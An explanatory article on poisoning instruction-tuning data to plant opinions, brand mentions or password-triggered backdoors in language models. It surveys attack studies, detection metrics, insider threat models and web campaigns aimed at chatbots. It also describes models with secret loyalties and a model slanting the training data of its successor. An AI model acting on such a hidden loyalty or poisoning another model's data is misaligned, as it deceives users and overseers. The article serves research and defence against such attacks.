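# Poisoning instruction-tuning data to change a language model's opinions, and tracing the responsible examples

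## What is being poisoned, and what counts as a model's opinion?

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training examples to give a machine-learning model a behaviour that its developer did not choose. In a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the planted behaviour can be an opinion. For example, the model might criticise a company whenever someone asks about it, or say something nice about a politician. The attacker only needs to get examples into the developer's training data, and does not need access to the model. A developer can look for poisoning by inspecting the data before training, questioning the trained model, or trying to trace a suspicious answer back to the examples that caused it.

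### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the developer runs a neural network over an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The pretrained model can complete "The capital of Germany is", but it makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, because its training text contains lists of questions (Patel, 2025, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*).

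Instruction tuning fixes this by training the model further in the same way, but on different text. The developer collects prompts paired with desired responses, called an instruction-tuning set, and trains the model to predict the responses. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) attacks Alpaca, an academic model trained on about 52,000 such pairs. Open sets have since grown. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) uses just four parts of one called Tülu 3, which together hold about 580,000 examples, more than half of them mathematics.

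This kind of fine-tuning is often only the first stage. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) places it before reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model further using people's preferences between answers. A view planted in the instruction-tuning data may therefore have to persist through later training.

### The loss, the gradient and why one example affects another

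Training pushes down a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the desired responses. For $N$ examples, each with a prompt $x_i$ and a response made of words $y_{i,1}, y_{i,2}, \dots$, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i, y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model gives to the next word. If the model gives the right word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the sum; at a probability of 0.05 it adds 3.0. In this version the prompt serves only as context and adds nothing, so the training pressure comes entirely from the responses.

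The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, has one entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\nabla L$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and repeats this on the next batch of examples.

Every answer the model gives depends on the same parameters, so a step that improves one response also shifts others. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) takes this interaction as its basic object of study. For a small step on a training response $u$, the change in the model's confidence in some other response $o$ is roughly

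$$\Delta\log p(o) \approx \eta\,\nabla\log p(o)\cdot\nabla\log p(u)$$

The dot product is large and positive when the two responses move the parameters in the same direction. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) splits one example's effect on another into the similarity between the two and the strength of the updating force, which comes from the gap between the model's prediction and the response in the data. Training on an example that the model already predicts well therefore changes the model very little.

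None of this requires much data. *LIMA* (2023) used 1,000 carefully chosen pairs to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. It proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all it knows in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style to use with people. Critics objected that on many tasks performance keeps improving with much more fine-tuning. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to make the hypothesis precise by measuring the length of the shortest program that adapts a given model to a task. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some tasks, but getting the best performance from a model that has only been pretrained could take megabytes or even gigabytes.

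Their tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, which are skills. A stance is probably easier to change than a skill, because a pretrained model has already processed both praise and criticism of most well-known subjects, and fine-tuning only has to change which of them the model produces. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, shifted a model's answers on criminal justice and the environment with 200 questions and answers about economics.

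### A clean example and a slanted one

Suppose a prompt asks for a short summary of the new timetable at Tarnwick Ferries, an invented company. A clean response might read: "Tarnwick will end its winter sailings in November. It cites falling passenger numbers; the island council disputes the figures." A mildly slanted one might read: "Tarnwick will end its winter sailings in November, another blow to islanders. It blames falling passenger numbers, a claim the council rejects."

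Both responses answer the request and report the same events, but the second adds "another blow" and replaces "cites" with "blames". Training on the second response makes those words slightly more probable after that prompt. It also makes similar words slightly more probable after other prompts about Tarnwick, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. One such example has almost no effect, but the effects of a few hundred with the same slant can add up.

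The second response is a poisoned example if somebody put it there to change the model. A careless writer could have produced the same sentence without intending to, and a reader could not tell the two cases apart from the text alone. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) draws a related distinction from classification tasks. In "clean-label" attacks, each poisoned example has a correct output, so a human checker has little to object to, while "dirty-label" attacks allow any output, including plainly wrong ones.

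### Targets, triggers and backdoors

The target, here Tarnwick, is whatever the attacker wants the model to speak differently about. It can be a person, a group, a country, a product or a political issue. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains its trigger, which can be a word, phrase or topic.

Suppose the poisoned model criticizes Tarnwick in every conversation about ferries. Anyone who asks it a few ordinary questions about the company has a chance of noticing. Suppose instead that it describes Tarnwick fairly unless the prompt also contains an unrelated phrase that the attacker chose in advance. This is a backdoor, and ordinary questions about Tarnwick won't reveal it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built both kinds of attack, one that changes a model's attitude generally and one that takes effect only when the prompt contains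 a password.

The distinction between a backdoor and a general shift in opinion is less clear when the trigger is also the target. Yan and colleagues define their trigger as a situation, "discussing Joe Biden", and train the model to be negative about Biden in that situation. They call this a backdoor, but concede in a footnote that "targeted poisoning" would be the stricter name. For someone testing the model, it behaves like a general shift, since any question about Biden triggers it.

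### What it means for a model to have an opinion

Poisoning research can leave aside whether a language model believes anything. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's ideology as a fairly stable pattern in the positions it expresses when questioned repeatedly. Political scientists similarly infer legislators' ideology from their recorded votes. Under this behavioural definition, a model's stated view of a subject is the stance it expresses when asked, measured over many questions.

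Models don't face the pressure towards consistency that social identity and reputation put on legislators, so their positions depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and the role it assigns. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters, and found that apparently moderate models often held strongly partisan positions on particular topics that cancelled out when averaged. An attacker who changes one view could leave a model's overall political score almost unchanged.

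### Four ways to measure a stated view

The most direct way to measure a model's opinion is to count its negative answers. For each of three targets (Joe Biden, OpenAI and abortion), Yan and colleagues collected 200 open-ended requests that differed from those in the training data, and had ChatGPT rate the sentiment of each response as positive, neutral or negative. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which a model does what the attacker wanted. It needs to be compared with the rate for an unpoisoned model, which here gave negative answers to none of the requests about Biden, 6% of those about OpenAI and 10% of those about abortion. With 200 requests, a rise from 10% to 14% is only eight more negative answers, which chance could easily produce. The researchers also tested the models on similar requests about contrasting topics, to check whether the shift in opinion was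 limited to the target.

Draganov and colleagues measure a model's opinion by asking for its favourites. They give the model 50 variants of "Name your favourite ___" and count how often it names the target. A looser count also accepts closely related answers, such as "Christianity" when the target is Catholicism. They also ask for the model's *least* favourite things, to distinguish a preference for the target from a tendency to mention it more often. The method is quick and needs no judgement of tone, but it is weak evidence of how the model would describe the target in an ordinary answer.

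Forced choices come from opinion surveys. The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, offers 62 propositions and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A program can score the labels without interpreting any prose, but models often decline to choose. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models, and all of them gave many invalid answers until the prompt required a choice. Some still declined after that. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates a model's tendency to avoid the question separately from its leaning when it does answer. That seems right for poisoning as well, since a model that has only become more likely to answer can look as if its opinions have changed.

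The last method uses another language model as a judge to score the political lean of free-text answers. Graham and colleagues had the judge score each answer from 0 to 100, rescaled the scores to 0–1, and averaged them over repeated answers. The shift on a given prompt, along a dimension such as social values, is the fine-tuned model's mean score minus the original model's. If the original model averages 0.60 on a question about prison sentences and the fine-tuned model averages 0.45, the shift is −0.15, which on their scale means a shift to the right.

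The judge may have leanings of its own. Graham and colleagues rescored their transcripts with three other judge models, two of them from different companies, and the new scores had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with the originals. A forced-choice version with no judge showed the same pattern. Absolute scores are less reliable than differences, though. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had three judges grade the same pairs of political texts for even-handedness. The share that passed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% depending on the judge, but the worst topics and the direction of the slant were the same for all three. A before-and-after comparison with a single judge is therefore more reliable than any claim that a model is, say, 12% biased.

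### How the wording moves the result

Röttger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same 62 propositions with ten nearly identical lead-ins. Telling the model to "state your opinion", instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, moved its economic score from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4, on axes that run from −10 to 10. Differences this large exceeded the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. The model also mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions when it had to pick an option but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote freely.

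Models newer than GPT-3.5 have the same problem. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) swapped politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants", while keeping the underlying question fixed. The swap reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of matched pairs for seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2% for three closed models.

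A model's answers also shift with the language of the prompt. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) ran the Political Compass Test in 14 languages with 11 phrasings of each prompt, and all seven models gave significantly different results in different languages. To measure the effect of wording, Amayuelas and colleagues asked 11 models for neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, and located each passage between arguments for and against that the same model had written. Differences between differently worded prompts to the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, accounted for 88% of the variation in those positions.

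A poisoning experiment therefore needs to ask a clean model and a poisoned one the same questions, in many wordings, and measure only the difference between their answers. Even then, the finding applies only to those questions in that format. Röttger and colleagues recommend "local rather than global claims". For example, a shift on "name your favourite" questions does not establish that there is also a shift in essays or news summaries.

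### Scoring a detector

Detecting poison needs its own measures, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Suppose a detector gives each training example a suspicion score and flags everything above 0.5. Two poisoned examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags, here one of two, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags, here one of three, or 33%.

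Both rates depend on the cut-off, but the AUC ("area under the curve") does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Here the poisoned example scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (in the other, it scores 0.4 and the clean one 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5. Researchers also use the AUC to evaluate influence functions and other methods that trace a behaviour to the examples responsible for it, by comparing the scores of those examples with the scores of the rest.

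A detector whose error rates sound good can still flag mostly clean examples and miss many poisoned ones in a dataset of realistic size. Yan and colleagues' main experiments used 52,000 examples, of which 520 were poisoned. Draganov and colleagues tuned one of their filters to a false positive rate of 5%. With that rate and a true positive rate of 80%, a detector would flag 416 of the poisoned examples and 2,574 clean ones. About six in seven flagged examples would be clean, and 104 poisoned ones would remain in the training data.

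## Who could insert the examples, and to what end?

A filter that catches a careless volunteer's bad examples may not stop the employee who wrote the filter. Security researchers therefore start with a threat model, a description of the attacker they want to stop. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. With instruction-tuning data, capability depends mostly on the attacker's access and the share of the examples they control.

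### Ways into the data

Strangers could contribute to some early instruction-tuning sets. Wan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that one called FLAN pooled many open datasets, and that OpenAI used examples people had typed into its website. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organisations still typically depend on crowdworkers and open-source contributors, and have trouble vetting the data they get. Developers also get data from outside contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues observe in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that an attacker could infiltrate one of these contractors. There is little research on how practical that would be.

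Users could also insert examples if the developer trains on their conversations or ratings. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn that a group of users could gradually shift a model by rating slanted answers highly. An early precedent is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot much simpler than today's. In 2016 it began posting offensive tweets after trolls interacted with it, and nobody had to break into its systems to cause this. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours, as *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts.

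Banerjee and Aarne think that poisoning post-training data (data for any stage after pretraining) usually takes an insider, because companies get most of it from private sources. They also suspect that developers, who expect tampering in web text, check post-training data less carefully. The insider might be an engineer with edit access or an executive who can override security controls. Known insider cases at technology companies involve theft and fraud, not poisoning. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) mentions a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and impostors who used stolen identities to get remote IT jobs. These cases at least make it plausible that a hostile state could place someone near the training data.

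The insider could also be a model. Developers use language models to write training responses and to grade other models' answers, so a model with goals of its own could slant the data that trains its successor. *Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025), a study from the London research programme LASR Labs, considers both a human employee and such a model. Banerjee and Aarne judged in mid-2026 that models probably couldn't carry out such an attack yet, but might be able to soon.

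### Knowledge and control

Outsiders usually can't see how a developer will filter the examples they plant, while an insider can inspect the filters beforehand. Banerjee and Aarne call the poisoning of web text "spray and pray" because the attacker can't control whether a planted page survives filtering, enters the training run or has the intended effect. Someone who uploads a dataset and hopes that a developer will use it is in much the same position.

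In the LASR study, the attacker knows the developer's defences, while the developer knows the official purpose of the training run but not the attacker's target or method. The researchers also used the model they later trained, Google's Gemma 3 12B, to write the poisoned responses. An outsider couldn't do this with an unreleased model.

Access largely determines how much of the data an attacker controls. If somebody uploads 1,000 slanted examples and a developer mixes them with 52,000 clean ones, 1.9% of the data is poisoned. An employee who can edit the final file could change all of it, and so could a model that writes every response.

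### What the attack has to leave intact

A developer fine-tunes a model for a purpose and will check whether the training achieved it. The LASR researchers therefore set three conditions for a realistic attack, arguing that a developer would catch any attack that failed one of them. The training run must still achieve its official purpose, the model's general abilities must not fall, and the poison must go unnoticed in both the data and the trained model's behaviour.

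In their experiments, the official purpose was to shorten the model's answers, while the hidden purpose was to make it fond of either the United Kingdom or turkeys. They took 10,000 prompts from the Alpaca dataset, generated brief responses from a model told to love the target, and removed any that openly mentioned it. For comparison, they also built a second attack using reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model being trained both for brevity and for praising the target.

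The researchers used the same kind of favourites test as *Phantom Transfer*, and also gave each trained model 50 choices between the target and an alternative. The original model never named the target as its favourite and chose it in about 20% of the comparisons. An attack counted as a success if the trained model named the target as its favourite at least 20% of the time or chose it in at least 40% of the comparisons. To succeed, the fine-tuning attack needed about 75% of the data and the reinforcement-learning attack about 25%.

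The answers became shorter, as the developer wanted. But scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 10 to 15 percentage points under every attack. That seems to violate the researchers' condition about general abilities, although some of the drop may have come from training the model to be brief. The examples got past review more easily, since none of the researchers' filters flagged more than 16% of them in the fine-tuning attacks.

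If a hidden attack needs three quarters of the data, only an insider, a major supplier or a data-generating model could carry it out. Yan and colleagues poisoned just 1% of their training set, but they used openly negative responses that a reviewer could read and object to. The two studies used different models and measures, so the gap between 1% and 75% is only a rough guide to how much more data a hidden attack needs.

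### From a slanted answer to a secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They consider ideological bias the least worrying kind of subversion, because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking the model about politically sensitive topics.

Questioning a model can reveal a broad bias in favour of, say, the Chinese Communist Party, but it could miss a single changed view or a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne also concede that people disagree about what counts as neutral, and that a developer who finds a bias will struggle to trace it to particular training examples.

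They rank states as the likeliest attackers and largely dismiss criminals, because criminals can make more money from ransomware or theft. This may underrate ordinary commercial motives. A company gains if chatbots recommend its products, and marketing firms already sell services to help brands with how chatbots describe them.

The most serious goal in this literature is a secret loyalty. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use the term for a model that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. This actor, the "principal", could be a state, a company or an executive. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, their summary of the work, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. Kwon and colleagues classify loyalties by how often they are active and how much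 freedom the model has in acting on them. A model that praises one politician when given a password is narrow in both respects. At the other extreme, a model would look for ways to help that politician in every task and decide for itself how to do so.

A planted opinion can therefore be a simple secret loyalty, but a broad loyalty in a model that writes software or supports military operations is far more dangerous. So far, researchers have built only narrow ones. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of up to 32 billion parameters to favour a politician under specific conditions. Kwon and colleagues list as an open question whether current methods can produce broad loyalties.

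Sources disagree somewhat about who would want to insert the examples. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk, especially once they have replaced their employees with obedient AI systems. A chief executive could then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and no other human would know. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as only moderately likely attackers, behind states. Much of the difference seems to be about timing, since a chief executive who still depends on human engineers has to deceive them or win them over.

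### Campaigns aimed at web text

On 6 August 2026, a website calling itself the Hanover Institute for Public Policy began publishing reports about Israel and the Palestinians. It published 124 reports in nine days, totaling more than 560,000 words, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). An American firm called Piro made the site for the Israeli government's advertising agency and has received $900,000 from the Israeli government, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026). A small disclaimer on the site disclosed the client, but the reports had no named authors.

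Wullman (2026) notes in *124 reports in nine days* that almost every report's title was a question someone might ask a chatbot. Much of the slant lay in the framing. For example, 20 of the reports answered accusations such as genocide or apartheid by noting that no court had issued a final verdict. Like "blames" in the Tarnwick summary, such wording can tilt a text without stating anything false.

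Piro advertises content "engineered for how LLMs [large language models] evaluate credibility". Its co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that the work for Israel was meant to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record. Piro's filings with the US government don't mention influencing language models, although filings for other pro-Israel work do, according to Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza*. An earlier campaign under Brad Parscale, a former manager of Donald Trump's re-election campaign, built nine websites openly meant to improve how chatbots portray Israel, Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reported.

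The text from these campaigns ends up in a chatbot's prompt, rather than in its training data as in instruction-tuning poisoning. Many chatbots search the web while answering a question and add the pages they find to the prompt, which is called retrieval. Retrieval leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so a page loses its influence once the search stops returning it. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes Hanover's output as apparently designed for retrieval. Scott Stouffer, whose company worked on the Parscale websites, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly and that people can only make a page more likely to be retrieved.

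Web pages can also enter pretraining data. Responsible Statecraft cites an investigation by the news outlet Drop Site that found several chatbots had been trained on the Parscale websites. Outsiders will usually find it hard to tell whether a chatbot was trained on a page or retrieved it. Neither route directly adds examples to an instruction-tuning set, but content from slanted pages could enter one if a developer uses a chatbot with web search to write training responses.

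The evidence on whether these campaigns work is mixed. ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover's material in response to neutral questions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659*. But when Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in language taken from one of the Parscale websites, the answer cited none of those sites. Israeli officials admit the results have been unimpressive so far, according to Wullman's Hebrew report for ynet (2026). A citation is weak evidence of influence, because a chatbot can cite a page and still disagree with it.

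### Has anyone poisoned an instruction-tuning set?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of someone planting opinions in an instruction-tuning set that a developer then used. The most similar cases differ in important ways.

Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that later became training data for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Users could then get around the model's safety rules. In this case an outsider poisoned a deployed model, but did so through web text collected for pretraining and didn't change the model's opinions.

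In a personal blog post, *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* (2026), the author claims to have uploaded a fine-tuning dataset to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and data, with a backdoor in 50 of its 1,050 examples. People supposedly downloaded it 2,400 times in six months before the author reported it. The story is unverified, the dataset is no longer online, and the planted behaviour concerned computer code rather than opinions. The author doesn't know whether anyone trained a model on it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a real break-in that began with a malicious dataset, but that dataset attacked the company's computers by running code and contained no slanted examples.

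The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because companies rarely publish their instruction-tuning data and the result of a successful attack would look like an ordinary opinion. Still, publishing a website is an easier way to influence chatbots today. It requires no access to the developer, and whoever commissioned it can check whether chatbots cite it.

### Attack, editorial choice or accident

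Suppose a developer finds 300 summaries that describe Tarnwick's decisions as "another blow to islanders". A rival ferry company may have paid a contractor to write them. The developer may have told its writers to take the passengers' side in stories about transport. Or the writers may have lived on islands and disliked Tarnwick. Training on the summaries would have the same effect in all three cases.

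An attack differs from an editorial choice in who authorised the slant and whether they disclosed it. Kwon and colleagues treat a loyalty as overt when it is written into a model spec, a developer's document on how its model should behave, because critics, customers and regulators can respond to it. Banerjee and Aarne define tampering as any secret *or* unauthorised modification. By that standard, a chief executive who secretly orders favourable answers about a friend is an attacker, even with the authority to give the order. They admit that the boundary is already unclear in human organisations, where news networks set editorial policies and companies restrict what employees say.

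Accidents are harder to rule out, because a slant can come from data that nobody meant to be political, such as Graham and colleagues' economics questions. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to be looking up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Kwon and colleagues use the case to illustrate what a secret loyalty might look like, whether or not anyone planned it.

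Records of who wrote each example, who approved it and what instructions they had would help most in telling these cases apart. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep auditable records of where their data came from. Without such records, correctly tracing the model's hostility to those 300 summaries can't establish whether the rival company paid for them.

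## How do openly slanted examples change what a model says?

The most direct way to change a model's view of a subject is to train it on responses that openly express the new view. Researchers first tried this on instruction-tuned models in 2023. Within a few months they had made models treat a phrase as praise, mention a brand name in unrelated answers and criticise a politician.

### Teaching a model that a phrase means praise

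Wan and colleagues studied classification tasks, in which each training response is a label such as "positive" or "negative". They fine-tuned language models from Google's T5 family, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The training data came from ten datasets, with about 500 examples from each. Half the datasets covered sentiment (whether a review praises a film, for example) and half covered toxicity (whether a comment is abusive). They poisoned five of the ten with examples that contained the phrase "James Bond" and carried the positive label.

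The test used negative texts from 13 tasks absent from the training data, including product reviews and hate-speech detection, with James Bond written into them. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training set, the model labelled 92.8% of these texts as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary texts didn't change. In one of the paper's illustrations, the poisoned model detects no threat in a remark that people who like James Bond films deserve to be shot.

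Those 100 examples were hostile sentences about James Bond with their labels flipped to positive. When the researchers used only correct labels, 100 examples produced a rate of 55.6%, and 400 produced 77.6%.

A simplified classifier explains the gap. Suppose it scores a text by adding up a weight for each phrase, $s = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is the number of times phrase $i$ occurs, and turns the score into a probability that the text is positive, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. When the label is positive, the loss changes with the weight of the trigger phrase $T$ at the rate

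$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -\frac{x_T}{1+e^{s}} = -x_T(1-p)$$

Gradient descent therefore raises the phrase's weight in proportion to $1-p$, the classifier's error. A sentence of sincere praise might have $p = 0.95$, which leaves an error of 0.05. An insult with a positive label might have $p = 0.05$ and an error of 0.95, so it raises the weight 19 times as much. After enough steps, the phrase outweighs the rest of the text.

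Language models are only roughly like this. Wan and colleagues used the same reasoning to choose their poisoned examples, and their method did much better than random choice on the toxicity tasks (70.7% against 37.7%) but worse on the sentiment tasks (69.2% against 83.8%). Still, the attack could override what a model had learned in pretraining. Poisoned models often treated even the phrase "this talentless actor" as a sign of praise.

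The effect spreads further when the poisoned examples come from a wider variety of tasks. In a related experiment, the researchers tried to make a model fail at any task that mentioned the trigger phrase. When they drew all 756 poisoned examples from two tasks, performance on new tasks fell by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost. When they spread the same number of examples over 36 tasks, performance fell by at least 42.9 points.

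The poisoned model misreads texts about James Bond, which isn't the same as having an opinion about him, and the researchers didn't test what it would write about him. The practical danger is in uses such as content moderation or counting favourable posts about a politician. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found only four papers in which researchers poisoned instruction-tuning data to change how a model treats a concept. The best-known successors to this attack dealt with free text instead of labels.

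### Getting a brand into the answers

Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, poisoned a set of 52,000 prompts and free-text responses. Their method, AutoPoison, uses a second language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to answer ordinary prompts while mentioning something the attacker wants to promote, such as McDonald's. Each poisoned example pairs the original prompt with the altered response.

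The researchers poisoned between 1% and 10% of the data and fine-tuned models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. They tested the models on about 15,000 prompts that people had written for a different dataset, and the models mentioned McDonald's more often as the poisoned share grew. Fluent responses from the second model had a larger effect than responses with a mechanically inserted phrase. An invented brand worked best, perhaps because the model had no earlier associations with it. The same method could also teach a model to refuse harmless questions and give plausible excuses.

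The researchers counted only whether a poisoned model mentioned McDonald's, so their results don't show that the model's view of the company changed. When they asked a poisoned model for an unpopular opinion, it said that McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain. It also put McDonald's at the top of a list of famous Swedish companies.

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of insertion on 12 newer open-weight models. The study added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones so that a model would name a chosen year, animal, place or person whenever it did one specific task, such as writing a poem from a title. The attack needs no trigger phrase, since the task itself sets it off. For 11 of the 12 models, the success rate passed 70% in the most vulnerable setting, but the average over all models and settings was 38.8%. The inserted content appeared in fewer than 0.5%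 of answers on other tasks.

Planted content can also reach models whose developers never touched the poisoned data. Many small "student" models learn from the outputs of a larger "teacher", a process called distillation. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) planted biases in teachers, including adverts and slanted narratives. In one version of the attack, the student showed the bias 6 to 29 times as often as the teacher on tasks that were new to both. The bias could still be uncommon in the student if the teacher rarely showed it on those tasks.

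### Answering as if told to criticise

Yan and colleagues tried to change the stance itself. They call their attack virtual prompt injection, because the poisoned model answers as if the user had added an instruction to be negative to each request about the target. They told text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, to write subtly negative responses to requests about the target. They then trained Alpaca on the requests and responses, leaving out that instruction.

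When 52 of these examples made up 0.1% of the training set, the share of negative answers about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%. The main experiments used 520 examples for each target and compared the attack with several alternatives. The table gives the percentage of negative answers in Yan and colleagues' tests.

| Model | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, unpoisoned | 0 | 6 | 10 |
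| Alpaca, unpoisoned, but told to be negative in the prompt | 11 | 21 | 25.5 |
| Alpaca with 520 fair responses about the target | 0.5 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Alpaca with 520 slanted responses to unrelated prompts | 10.5 | 34.5 | 22 |
| Alpaca with 520 slanted responses about the target | 44.5 | 72 | 32 |
| text-davinci-003, told to be negative in the prompt | 44 | 76.5 | 34 |

The fair responses made almost no difference, so the change comes from the slant, not the extra attention to Biden. Slanted responses to unrelated prompts had less effect, probably because those prompts left little natural room to mention him. The poisoned model was also much more negative than a clean model that the researchers told to be negative.

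Yan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI was the easiest target because the pretraining data contained relatively little about it, while people have argued about abortion for decades. This explanation is plausible and fits the result with the invented brand. But text-davinci-003, which wrote the training responses, was also most negative about OpenAI and least negative about abortion, so the poisoned model may simply have copied a weaker slant on abortion from its training data.

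The attack could also make answers more positive. Positive answers about abortion rose from 35.5% to 73%. For Biden they rose only from 82.5% to 93%, because the clean model was already favourable. The researchers also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and 29% of its answers about Biden were negative, against 0.5% for a clean model.

Answers about other subjects barely changed. After the attack on Biden, the share of negative answers rose from 0% to 1.5% for Kamala Harris and from 35.5% to 36% for Donald Trump. The largest side effect came from the attack on OpenAI, which raised the share of negative answers about DeepMind from 6.2% to 11.5%.

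The slant did lower the quality of the poisoned model's answers about Biden, which GPT-4, acting as judge, rated at 5.3 out of 10, down from 7.3. Its ratings for general requests hardly changed. text-davinci-003's ratings fell about as much when it was told to be negative, so the drop seems to come from the biased content rather than a loss of ability. Users may not notice the drop, since they see only a few answers rather than the hundreds a judge can compare. When the researchers read the answers, they found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources.

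In more recent work on steering sentiment, Draganov and colleagues kept much of this design. They also poisoned the Alpaca dataset, with targets that included Catholicism, Stalin and Ronald Reagan, but their examples avoid open statements about the target.

### Why the model learns the slant

Suppose an attacker writes 52 slanted responses about Tarnwick Ferries. They cover different topics, such as fares, a new ship and the winter timetable, and their wording differs, but they all criticise Tarnwick. The model could lower its loss by memorising each response separately. It could also raise the probability of critical words whenever Tarnwick comes up, which improves its predictions on all 52 at once.

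To see why training favours the general change, write the gradient from poisoned example $i$ as $g_i = c + e_i$. Here $c$ is the part that all the poisoned examples have in common, and $e_i$ is the part peculiar to that example. Over $n$ examples the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i = n\,c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

If the parts peculiar to each example are unrelated and average to zero, the size of their sum grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. With 52 examples, the common part is 52 times as large as for a single example, while the rest is only about seven times as large. Real gradients are messier, partly because they change during training, but the calculation explains how small hints in many examples can add up to a general tendency.

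Clean examples can counteract the slant, but mostly when they concern the same subject. Alpaca's original data contained only seven prompts that mentioned Biden, so it did little to offset the poisoned examples. Yan and colleagues kept 0.5% of the data poisoned and added fair responses to requests about Biden. Negative answers fell from 44.5% to 29% when these made up another 0.25% of the data, and to 13% when there were twice as many fair examples as poisoned ones. A developer could protect a few subjects this way, but the researchers point out that covering every controversial one would be hard.

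The rest of the clean data probably helps to keep the attack narrow, because a model that became negative about everybody would predict thousands of ordinary responses badly. A model that is negative only about Biden still fits nearly the whole dataset, so the attacker doesn't need to write many neutral examples about other politicians to get a targeted effect.

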